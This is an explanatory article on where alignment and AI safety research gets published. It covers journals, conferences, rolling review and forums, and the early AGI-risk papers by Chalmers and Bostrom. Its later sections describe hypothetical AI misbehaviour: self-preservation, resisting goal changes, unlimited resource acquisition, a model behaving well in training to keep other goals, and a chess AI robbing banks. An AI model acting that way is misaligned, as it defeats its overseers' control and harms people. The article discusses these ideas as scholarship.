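# Journals and rolling-review outlets for alignment and AI safety research

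## What does a journal do for a research paper?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Alignment research is the part concerned with whether a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. The work includes experiments on trained models, mathematical theory about how agents behave, philosophical argument about values and risk, and studies of how companies and governments should control the technology. Most of it appears as preprints (papers that authors post publicly before or without peer review), conference papers, reports on AI laboratories' websites, and posts on specialist forums. Academic journals, the usual place to publish research in medicine and most of the natural sciences, carry only a small part of it.

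Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. To count papers, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, needed a definition. Its *How we define AI safety tools* covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring, but excludes most public policy and most theoretical argument about what fairness or ethics should mean. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, used a narrower definition. They included work motivated by "transformative" AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society, and excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without that concern. A typical paper on fooling image classifiers therefore meets only ETO's definition.

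### The four functions of a journal

The scientific journal goes back to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, started the *Philosophical Transactions*. A dated report in the journal secured its author's claim to have made a discovery first, which gave researchers a reason to share results they might otherwise have kept to themselves. The Society's Council reviewed the contributions Oldenburg received and approved a selection for printing. Over time, the monthly issues also became a record that later readers could consult.

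Scholars of publishing still describe journals in these terms. Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Changes in the value chain*, call the four functions registration, awareness, certification and archiving. Registration records who reported a result and when. Awareness means that people who could use the result find out about it. Archiving keeps a stable copy that readers can find and cite decades later. Certification is the judgment that the work meets the standard of the field. Journals make this judgment through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before the journal decides whether to publish it.

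Certification can affect how much a paper claims, as well as whether it passes. Roosendaal and colleagues draw on a description of peer review as a negotiation over how large a claim an article may make, with harder negotiations for larger claims. If a team finds that a training method reduces deceptive answers in two small models and writes that the method makes language models honest, reviewers will probably ask for tests on more models or a more modest claim.

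Researchers no longer need a journal for most of this. AI researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online preprint repository, often before submitting them anywhere. The AI Index (2021), an annual statistical survey of the field from Stanford University, credits this practice with greatly speeding up the spread of findings. arXiv covers registration by putting a public date on each paper, awareness by giving everyone access to it, and archiving by keeping the earlier versions when authors revise. It does not cover certification, because its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category, but not whether its results are correct.

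A paper can circulate for years before a journal certifies it. Riedel and Deibel note that "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but not formally published until 2020. In the meantime, anyone could use or attack its argument. Publication added certification and a final version to cite.

Forums are weaker substitutes for a journal. The most important here are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post arguments and early results, and readers vote and comment. A post has a public date and can reach readers within hours, but its author can edit or delete it, and it lasts only as long as somebody maintains the site. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Researching Alignment Research*, that the field's focus on speed leaves the research landscape opaque and hard for young researchers to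 enter.

Whether comments certify a paper depends on who writes them. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a venue set up in 2026 for this research, say that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, but that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They add that experts generally get no reward for time spent on such reviews, because universities regard them as informal. *The journal is dead, long live the journal*, an essay on the same four functions, argues that open peer review, which some prominent journals had already adopted, provides both registration and certification.

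### One paper's way through a journal

To submit a paper to a journal, its authors upload the manuscript and confirm that no other journal is considering it. A senior editor reads the paper, or sometimes only the abstract and introduction, and decides whether to send it to reviewers. If the topic is outside the journal's scope or the work looks too weak, the editor rejects it without review, which is called a desk rejection.

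A paper that passes the initial screening goes to an action editor (called an "associate editor" or "handling editor" at many journals), who recruits its reviewers and either decides on the paper or recommends a decision. The action editor usually looks for two or three people who know the subject, and may have to ask many more before enough agree. Authors can often suggest reviewers. The Alignment Journal plans to allow this but to invite at most one of the people suggested.

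Some journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors do not know who is reviewing it. Others use double-blind review, which hides both identities so that a famous name or an unknown university has less influence on the verdict. Preprints weaken this protection because a reviewer can often find the authors by searching for the title. Reviewer anonymity lets junior researchers criticize senior ones without fear of reprisal, but it also lets careless reviewers avoid the consequences.

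The reviewers then write reports on what the paper claims, whether the evidence supports it and what is missing. The action editor reads the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. Most papers that are eventually published go through revision first. The authors submit a new manuscript with a reply to each criticism. The same reviewers may read the new version, and there can be several rounds.

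Many journals print the dates of these steps on the first page. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) published *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, a statistical survey of the field's literature, in a Malaysian mathematics and informatics journal. The journal received it on 30 August 2025, received the revised version on 16 September, accepted it on 30 September and published it on 31 October. Two months is very fast. At many established journals the reviewers alone take longer, and a year between submission and publication is not unusual.

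After acceptance, the publisher edits and typesets the text and assigns it a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the article even if the website moves. The result is the version of record, which other researchers should cite. Authors cannot quietly change it afterwards; if they find an error, the journal publishes a correction or, in serious cases, a retraction. Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science then index (list) the article if they cover the journal, and many universities require indexing before a paper counts towards a job or a promotion.

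Journals are archival venues, which means that the published version is the permanent version of record and the authors may not publish the same work again in another journal or conference. A preprint normally does not break this rule, so a paper can appear both on arXiv and in a journal.

### Conferences, rolling review, preprint servers and forums

In machine learning, large annual conferences do most of the certifying. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each has one submission deadline a year, so the organizers need thousands of reviewers at once and recruit many of them from the people who submitted. Authors usually get one short period to answer the reviews before a decision on a fixed date. Reviewers cannot ask for six months of new experiments on this schedule. A rejected paper typically goes to the next conference, where new reviewers start the review over. Most conferences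 also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with lighter review. Workshop papers usually do not count as archival, so authors can present early work there and formally publish it later.

Rolling-review outlets take submissions throughout the year, either continuously or in frequent cycles, instead of setting an annual deadline. Each paper moves at its own pace. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a rolling-review journal that takes papers of roughly conference length, reviews them double-blind and in public, and aims for a quick turnaround. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the main language-technology conferences, works in cycles and leaves publication decisions to the conferences.

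The table compares the usual arrangements. The times are rough, and individual venues depart from them.

| Outlet | Deadline | Who judges the paper | Length | Time until readers see it | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional journal | None, except for special issues on one theme | Two or three invited specialists and an editor | Long papers welcome | Several months to two years | Archival, fixed version of record |
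| Machine learning conference | Usually once a year | Three or more reviewers from a large pool | About eight to ten pages plus appendices | Four to eight months | Main proceedings archival, workshops usually not |
| Rolling-review outlet | None, or every few weeks or months | Reviewers under an action editor or area chair | Mostly conference length | Two to six months | Depends on the outlet; TMLR is archival |
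| Preprint server | None | Moderators, for subject and basic form only | Any | Days | Permanent, but authors can add versions |
| Forum | None | Readers, through votes and comments | Any | Minutes | Authors can edit or delete |

Many papers appear in several of the venues in this table. A team may share an idea on the Alignment Forum, post the full paper on arXiv a few months later, present it at a workshop and finally publish it at ICML. By then the people most interested have probably read it.

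### Where safety papers appear

No one has reliably counted how safety papers divide among journals, conferences, preprints and forums. The partial counts vary so much that most of the variation must come from how each team searched.

The survey by Azmi and colleagues comes closest to a direct answer. They searched Scopus, up to June 2025, for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and analyzed 608 of them. Conference papers made up 52% and journal articles 31%, with book chapters and reviews making up most of the rest. *Philosophical Studies* was the most common journal, with 12 papers, followed by *AI & Society* with 10.

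That share for journals is almost certainly too high. A phrase search finds papers that use the term "AI safety", which technical papers on interpretability or reward design often don't. The 608 documents include only 17 from the NeurIPS proceedings. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, instead used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers, with fairness, general reliability and truthfulness in separate categories. By the end of 2024, the three conferences had accepted 585 safety papers, nearly as many as Azmi and colleagues found across all venues over three decades. In 2026, safety papers made up 8.3% of acceptances at ICLR and ICML, up from 0.3% across the three conferences in 2019.

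The number of articles found depends as much on the definition of AI safety as on the search method. ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a broad definition, lists 646 English-language articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone between 2019 and 2024, more than the worldwide set from Scopus.

Conference counts leave out journals. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, all from ten conferences. The field's topics also reach the main proceedings unevenly. In the three-conference count, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 papers. AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, accounts for 9, although it is an active area of research, so its papers are presumably appearing elsewhere.

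Preprints are even harder to count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly from Scopus and Web of Science, and warned that safety research often appears first on arXiv and that their method would miss important work there and on the forums. One review that did count preprints, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), covers only the subfield of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Of its 112 studies, 40 were journal articles, 35 were arXiv preprints and 31 were conference papers. Journals do better here than in any of the other counts, but the result shouldn't be generalized to alignment as a whole, because safety cases come from older branches of engineering, such as aviation and nuclear power, that have well-established journals.

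The best figure for forums comes from a 2022 survey cited in *Unintentional AI safety research*, another LessWrong post. About half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, but the survey predates the rapid growth of safety work at the big conferences.

A better count would need a list of safety papers, and none exists. To compare AI ethics with AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took every paper from two conferences for the ethics side. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and research groups and from individual researchers. Even a complete list would keep changing. Riedel and Deibel dated each preprint by its first appearance and redated it once it was formally published, so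 their count for a past year could shrink as preprints from that year were published.

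## Why does alignment research rarely appear in journals?

Alignment researchers took most of their publishing habits from computer science, where conferences have been the main place to publish since the 1980s. They also have their own reasons to do without journals, which come from where they work, how fast their subject changes, and how few people could review a paper when the field was young.

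### How computing came to prefer conferences

In most sciences, researchers present unfinished work at conferences and publish the finished version in a journal. Computer scientists publish the finished version at the conference and usually don't submit it to a journal afterward. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, cites a German Research Foundation report that found no other field in which conference papers play the central role.

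In *Conferences, Community, and Technology*, Grudin traces American computer science's move from journals to conferences to word processors. He doubts the usual explanation, that a fast-moving field needed fast publication, because neuroscience and physics also move quickly and kept their journals, as did computer scientists in Europe and Asia. Before the 1980s, a conference needed expensive typesetting to print its papers. By the middle of that decade, authors could format their own pages, and conferences handed out the finished volume at the meeting. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, printed many more copies than there were attendees and sold the rest cheaply to libraries and by mail. Anyone could then get a conference paper years later, which had been the purpose of journals.

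A rule change then made journal articles harder to write. ACM and IEEE, the engineering society, had once let authors republish conference papers in journals, sometimes word for word. When proceedings became permanent, both societies began to discourage this as self-plagiarism, and journal editors asked for more and more new material. Authors who had already published at a selective conference faced months of extra work to publish the same idea again. Senior colleagues told Grudin, who edited an ACM journal from 1997 to 2003, that they considered journals irrelevant.

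University promotion committees were slower to change, since many of their members came from departments where only journal articles counted. In August 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, approved a memo for these committees, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. CRA argued that experimental researchers were right to prefer conferences, because papers reached print in about 7 months, rather than one to two years at a journal, and got four or five reviews rather than two or three. Authors could also present their work to their peers in person. CRA conceded that conference papers were short and that authors had little time to polish them, but held that conferences were better in the ways that mattered most.

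The memo made an exception for theorists, who had long extended their conference papers into journal articles. Alignment has a similar division: researchers who train models and measure the results favor conferences, as the experimentalists did, while philosophers who write about AI risk come from a discipline that still publishes mainly in journals.

CRA's current guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), still calls conferences the primary venue and rates them "on par with or preferred to journals".

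### The machine learning editors who resigned

Machine learning had a leading journal, *Machine Learning*. Its publisher, Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120. Kluwer also kept the copyright, and authors could not post their articles on their own web pages.

In 2000 Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) as a free alternative. She took the idea from an existing free online journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. According to JMLR's own history, volunteers ran the new journal and promised reviews within six weeks. Authors kept their copyright. In October 2001 forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board, about two-thirds of it, announced their resignations and endorsed JMLR. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support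 for JMLR*, they argued that a journal should give everyone immediate access "at a cost that excludes no one". The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who later became prominent in warning about the risks of AI.

Kluwer (2001) answered that *Machine Learning* had unequalled prestige, rejected over 55% of submissions and published more than 1,300 pages a year. Robert Holte, its editor, told the *Boston Globe* that JMLR had famous editors but no track record. JMLR soon built one, coming first among 74 AI journals in the 2002 citation rankings.

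The editors had objected to a journal's price and limits on access, but they still believed in journals and hoped JMLR would become the field's flagship. It became the leading journal, yet researchers kept sending most of their work to conferences. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) attributes this to conferences' faster review and publication, better visibility and larger impact. Those advantages evidently outweighed JMLR's free access and good reputation.

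### The debate of 2009

In May 2009 Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, asked in an editorial whether computing was "driving on the wrong side of the publication road" by preferring conferences to journals. He wrote that conference committees reviewed under extreme time pressure and fell short of careful refereeing. Journals were supposed to provide that later, but authors published journal versions of only a small fraction of conference papers. He also thought speed no longer justified the preference for conferences, because physicists already spread their results quickly through arXiv and *Science* typically reached a decision in two months.

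Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, went further that August in a Communications of the ACM column called "Time for Computer Science to Grow Up". He wanted archive sites to distribute papers, and journals to judge them. Conferences would meet less often, accept every reasonable paper and publish no proceedings. He argued, against CRA's memo, that the web had made time to print less relevant, and that two or three careful reports were better than four or five rushed ones. He also thought that committees deciding by consensus favoured safe, technical papers over new directions. As evidence, he noted that nearly half of the papers that had won the Gödel Prize, a major award for theory, had either failed at first to get into the top theory conferences or never appeared there. Some of those authors may never have submitted to these conferences, which weakens the evidence.

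In a comment on *Conferences vs. journals in computing research* (2009), a blog post about Vardi's editorial, an anonymous theorist said they knew of half a dozen cases in which authors still proudly listed conference papers with serious mistakes. The two main theory conferences, FOCS and STOC, did not publish corrections because they expected the journal version to contain them, but often no journal version followed. The commenter added that a journal referee can require authors to fix an unclear proof before acceptance, whereas a conference reviewer can only suggest it. Other commenters disagreed, and one said that the conference reviews they had received were as good as their journal reviews.

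Jano van Hemert, in a letter to the magazine, replied that the journals would have to change first, since most took at least a year to reach a decision. In *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, Vardi agreed that journals were slow and blamed the researchers who edited and refereed them. Conference reviewers finish their reviews because they have firm deadlines, while journal reviewers can keep putting theirs off. Mandrioli, a software engineering researcher in Milan, argued that some of the delay was justified because highly technical papers take a long time to check. He also pointed to journals that had sped up by having someone read each paper quickly before full review.

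Little changed, as Grudin had predicted. He valued the extra reflection that journal revision gives authors, but thought a return to journals was unlikely because computing departments already counted conference papers in hiring and promotion.

### Why alignment researchers go further

This history explains why alignment researchers submit to NeurIPS before considering a journal, but not why so much of their work appears only on forums and laboratory websites.

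Alignment research rarely appears in journals partly because journals are slow. An experiment on a language model tests one version of it, and the big laboratories now replace their leading models every few months. If a journal takes a year to publish the results, few people will still use the model that was tested. The findings may well apply to its successors, but other researchers will want to see them in time to influence how the next model is trained.

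Employers also influence whether researchers write journal papers. Fortnow noted that some universities still required them for promotion, which gave computer scientists at least one reason to write them. But much alignment research developed outside universities. When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its founders listed OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the organizations supporting the field, alongside university centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Researchers at companies do not come up for tenure, so they get little credit there for a journal article that takes months.

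It can also be hard to find reviewers who know the problem. For example, a general AI journal might receive a paper on whether a model could behave well in training in order to keep different goals afterwards. A reviewer who hasn't seen this argument before may reject it as speculation, or accept it without noticing that others have already answered it. In 2018 the Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 members, many of whom would have been the author's colleagues or rivals. The most abstract work is the hardest to publish. When *An alignment journal coming soon* announced plans for the Alignment Journal, one reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, and conceded that it would be "especially hard for reviewers to judge".

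Conferences also have trouble finding qualified reviewers for new topics. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) says that even experienced reviewers may struggle where expert communities are still emerging. A journal editor can at least spend several weeks looking for three suitable reviewers. The shortage is therefore a poor reason to prefer conferences to journals, though it does support having an outlet where the specialists already talk to each other.

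The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they expected a forum to review ideas faster and more comprehensively, and to help the field form good standards and methods. Their first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, which they thought required coordinating many researchers who worked at different organizations and took very different approaches. The team behind LessWrong opened the forum on 29 October 2018 to replace a smaller one from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

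The founders also had evidence that researchers wanted to read things no journal would print. They asked 34 people invited to the trial version to rate from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New machine learning research on alignment scored 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1.

The forum did restrict posting. Only members could post there directly, and everyone else had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote the post. One researcher worried about how it would look to outsiders that they had to go through a website about "rationality" to post on a safety forum. But nobody had to assess a post before it appeared or respond to it afterwards.

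According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in the forum's first three years. That is four or five comments per post, though many comments are much less thorough than a referee's report. The forum has been fast, as its founders expected, but review has been less comprehensive than they hoped because a few popular posts get the closest attention. Workshops do not provide comprehensive review either. The Alignment Journal's founders describe them in *An alignment journal features and policies* as expensive to attend and poor at filtering for quality.

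### Conferences under load

The case for journals has become stronger since 2009 because machine learning conferences have grown so much. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020. In 2025, its main track had 20,518 reviewers and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions (24.5%). The chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and makes decisions noisier. Some reviewers also raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticized the paper in private.

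ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355 of them (27.4%). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. The organizers used software to find reviews written entirely by AI, and rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and gave each paper a new area chair.

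The next round was far larger. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 and expect ICLR 2027 to pass 60,000. A table that Hiemstra (2026) shared in October listed 55,972 submissions to ICLR 2027, more than in all of ICLR's earlier years combined.

ICLR responded by limiting how many papers each author may submit. For 2027, no author may appear on more than 20 papers. An author who has never published at a major AI conference may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. The ICLR chairs defended the rule for newcomers with figures from the year before, when about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organizers rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest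 at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. The chairs admitted that many papers in this group were excellent. They also admitted that the rule would constrain researchers from other disciplines and tempt qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

Alignment has many such newcomers. A philosopher or physicist who has published only on the Alignment Forum can submit one paper to ICLR but needs a qualified co-author to submit a second.

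Submission limits probably save little work. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated conference review, fitting their model to two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In the simulation, ICLR's rule for newcomers blocked 3.6% of submissions, saved about 4% of reviewers' hours and did not improve the choice of papers. The blocked papers were about as good as the others, because past acceptance is a poor guide to an author's ability when review is this noisy. These results depend on the model's assumptions about authors, but the conclusions held when Arbuzov and colleagues varied how closely an author's ability predicted the quality of their papers.

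Preprint servers have also begun to limit submissions. Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv recently capped the number of papers an individual may submit.

### Journal-style review, hybrids and the replies

Most recent proposals would keep conferences but change how they review papers. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, want authors to rate the reviews they receive and conferences to reward good reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) proposes a credit system for reviewing, on the grounds that polite requests have failed. Both proposals might increase reviewers' effort, but neither gives authors time to run new experiments.

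Arbuzov and colleagues propose that researchers rank short summaries of all the papers and fully review only the best 30% or so. In their simulation, this takes a little over half the reviewing hours used today and improves selection. But authors whose papers are rejected at the first stage would get no written review, so they would lose much of the help that journal review is supposed to provide.

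Other researchers would have conferences borrow more from journals. The database field has done so since 2008 through its journal *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). Authors can submit every month, and reviewers can ask for a revision and read the new version. Authors publish accepted papers in the journal and present them at the next VLDB conference. JMLR tried something similar in 2013, when it let leading conferences offer a track that sent papers straight to the journal. JMLR required enough time for one round of revision and an area chair who was also a JMLR action editor.

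*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in about 300 papers at language-technology conferences, suggests treating ACL Rolling Review and *Findings*, the series for sound papers that miss the main conference program, as equivalent to a journal. A conference talk would then be an extra distinction for some of the accepted papers. The proposal cites TMLR, which already works much like this. It argues that conferences need a new purpose because they are now slower than preprints and less rigorous than journals.

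Boaz Barak, a theorist, gave the fullest defence of conferences in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a 2016 reply to Fortnow that predates most of these proposals. He argued partly that if researchers write X papers a year and spend Y hours reviewing them, the average paper gets Y/X hours, whatever the type of venue. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 30,709 papers at NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours, or six hours each. Moving those papers to journals would not add reviewers, but it could save time, because a journal's reviewers already know a paper when the revision arrives, whereas reviewers at each new conference start over. The amount saved would depend on how often authors resubmit.

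Barak argued that deadlines get reviews done. As an editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, he had to chase reviewers for every paper, and he estimated that at that rate he would have needed decades to handle as many papers as he did in six months as chair of FOCS. This is a serious objection to journals with no timetable, but it has much less force against PVLDB, whose monthly deadlines let the editors line up reviewers in advance.

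He also valued the way a conference committee sees all the submissions together, which helps junior members compare and judge them. The committee's membership changes every year, so no small group of senior editors controls what gets in. This description fits a theory conference with a few hundred submissions, but at NeurIPS or ICLR each reviewer sees only a handful of papers, and the chairs have to reconcile scores from thousands of people who have read different ones.

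In Barak's view, a talk conveys a paper's main ideas better than the text does, and he favoured a hybrid of conference and journal that would keep the talks. The conference would choose papers of broad interest, and the journal would accept them automatically, then check their correctness and work with the authors on revisions. Halpern and Parkes (2011) had argued for a similar division of labour in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*.

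A hybrid of this kind is attractive for alignment because specialists could check a paper carefully after it had been presented. But it needs a partner conference, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety. A safety journal would have to partner with NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, whose committees would still decide which safety papers reached the journal, or find and select papers itself.

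## Which journals first published on the risks of artificial general intelligence?

Between 2010 and 2017, before the big machine learning conferences accepted many safety papers, a few journals published work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). None was a leading technical AI journal. Most of the work appeared in special issues, for which guest editors usually find the papers and recruit the reviewers.

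### What the papers meant by AGI

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) used "AGI" to mean a system that would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. It would understand natural language and solve problems in general, but not necessarily think like a human. Most AI systems at the time were "narrow", such as a chess program that could do nothing but play chess.

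No AGI system existed, and few AI researchers were trying to build one. Müller (2014) wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that nearly all work in AI was on specialised technology far removed from general intelligence. The papers therefore relied mostly on philosophical argument. Many discussed how AGI might lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in almost every field. The statistician I. J. Good had described one route in 1965, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers often called it "the singularity".

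### Chalmers and his commentators

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk on the singularity in 2009 and published a 59-page paper on it, *The Singularity* (2010), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He regretted that most discussion of the idea had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and suspected that academics had stayed away because the idea was so speculative. He set out the argument in numbered premises, hoping to make opponents say which one they rejected.

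Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a disaster or a decision not to build such systems prevents it. He based the first step mainly on the claim that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. For the second, he assumed that whoever builds AI will use a method they can improve. For the third, he used Good's argument that more intelligent systems are better at designing intelligent systems.

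The journal then gave two issues to replies. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) says that he and Chalmers had the idea at a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson. As guest editor, Awret invited commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others, and also received some unsolicited ones. He does not say whether referees read the commentaries.

In his reply, also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 contributions, whose authors included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, and eleven were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Chalmers complained that four of these seven had not really engaged with his premises.

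Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that machines could go on improving forever without getting very far if each improvement was much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his argument already required every improvement to be at least a certain size. This answers the logical objection but, as Chalmers acknowledged, leaves open whether machines could keep making improvements of that size. Other contributors wrote about what to do if Chalmers was right. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, analysed how to confine an AI so that it could not affect the outside world. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, proposed building a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better.

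The original paper became widely cited. The citation database SciVal credits Chalmers's paper with 427 citations, which is a lot for a philosophy article.

### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

Chalmers was mainly concerned with whether superintelligence would arrive, whereas Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked what goals it would have. Bostrom's paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on AI and philosophy, in a special issue edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller. In *Introduction*, Müller (2012) describes the contents as leading invited papers from PT-AI, a conference he held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. The papers still had to pass two stages of review, according to the conference page, and Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees.

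Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. An agent can use this skill for any end, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole aim of calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island.

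Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily discover what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire supports this, but Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

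Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and considered him irrational. Bostrom replied that such a man could still be excellent at planning, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to store a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

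His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. He discussed five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, since it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. It has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. It also has reasons to become more intelligent so it can make better decisions, to improve its technology so it can get more from the same materials, and to acquire resources.

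A modest final goal might not limit this last tendency. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep going if it could use resources without giving anything up and had nothing better to do.

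Bostrom qualified each of the five instrumental goals. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or do without extra knowledge if it had reliable advisers. Expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or equally powerful rivals.

Together, the two claims imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile to people. A machine whose only goal was to calculate decimals of pi would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and humans could be both a resource and a threat. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most decimals. But if destroying humanity later became the way to produce more, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that it was safe.

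How much danger the orthogonality and convergence theses imply depends on further assumptions. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom said little about which goals developers would produce, beyond suggesting that simple goals are probably easier to build than human values. The convergence thesis applies only to agents that pursue goals some way into the future. Müller later objected that a superintelligence might have no goals or no individual identity.

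Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had already made a similar argument in two 2008 papers, which Bostrom called pioneering. But Bostrom's version became the standard one, and he reused it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter with the same title as his paper.

Müller also published a sceptical paper by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for forty years. It directly follows Bostrom's paper in the 2012 special issue of *Minds and Machines*. Dreyfus warned against the "first step fallacy", the assumption that early success in AI puts researchers on the way to human-level intelligence.

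### The Oxford conference issue of 2014

Müller's next special issue was entirely about risk. It came from a conference that he and Bostrom organised at Oxford in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of AGI researchers. Müller reports that the conference accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. There were also two keynote talks. Nine of these 13 contributions arrived in time and passed a further check by Müller, who also ran them through plagiarism software. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI) published them in June 2014, eighteen months after the conference.

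Omohundro argued that even a chess program could become dangerous if it was capable enough and its only goal was to win. It might break into computers or rob banks to get resources for playing better chess. He wanted developers to start with systems whose safety they could prove mathematically. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions about AI, including one by Omohundro, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones.

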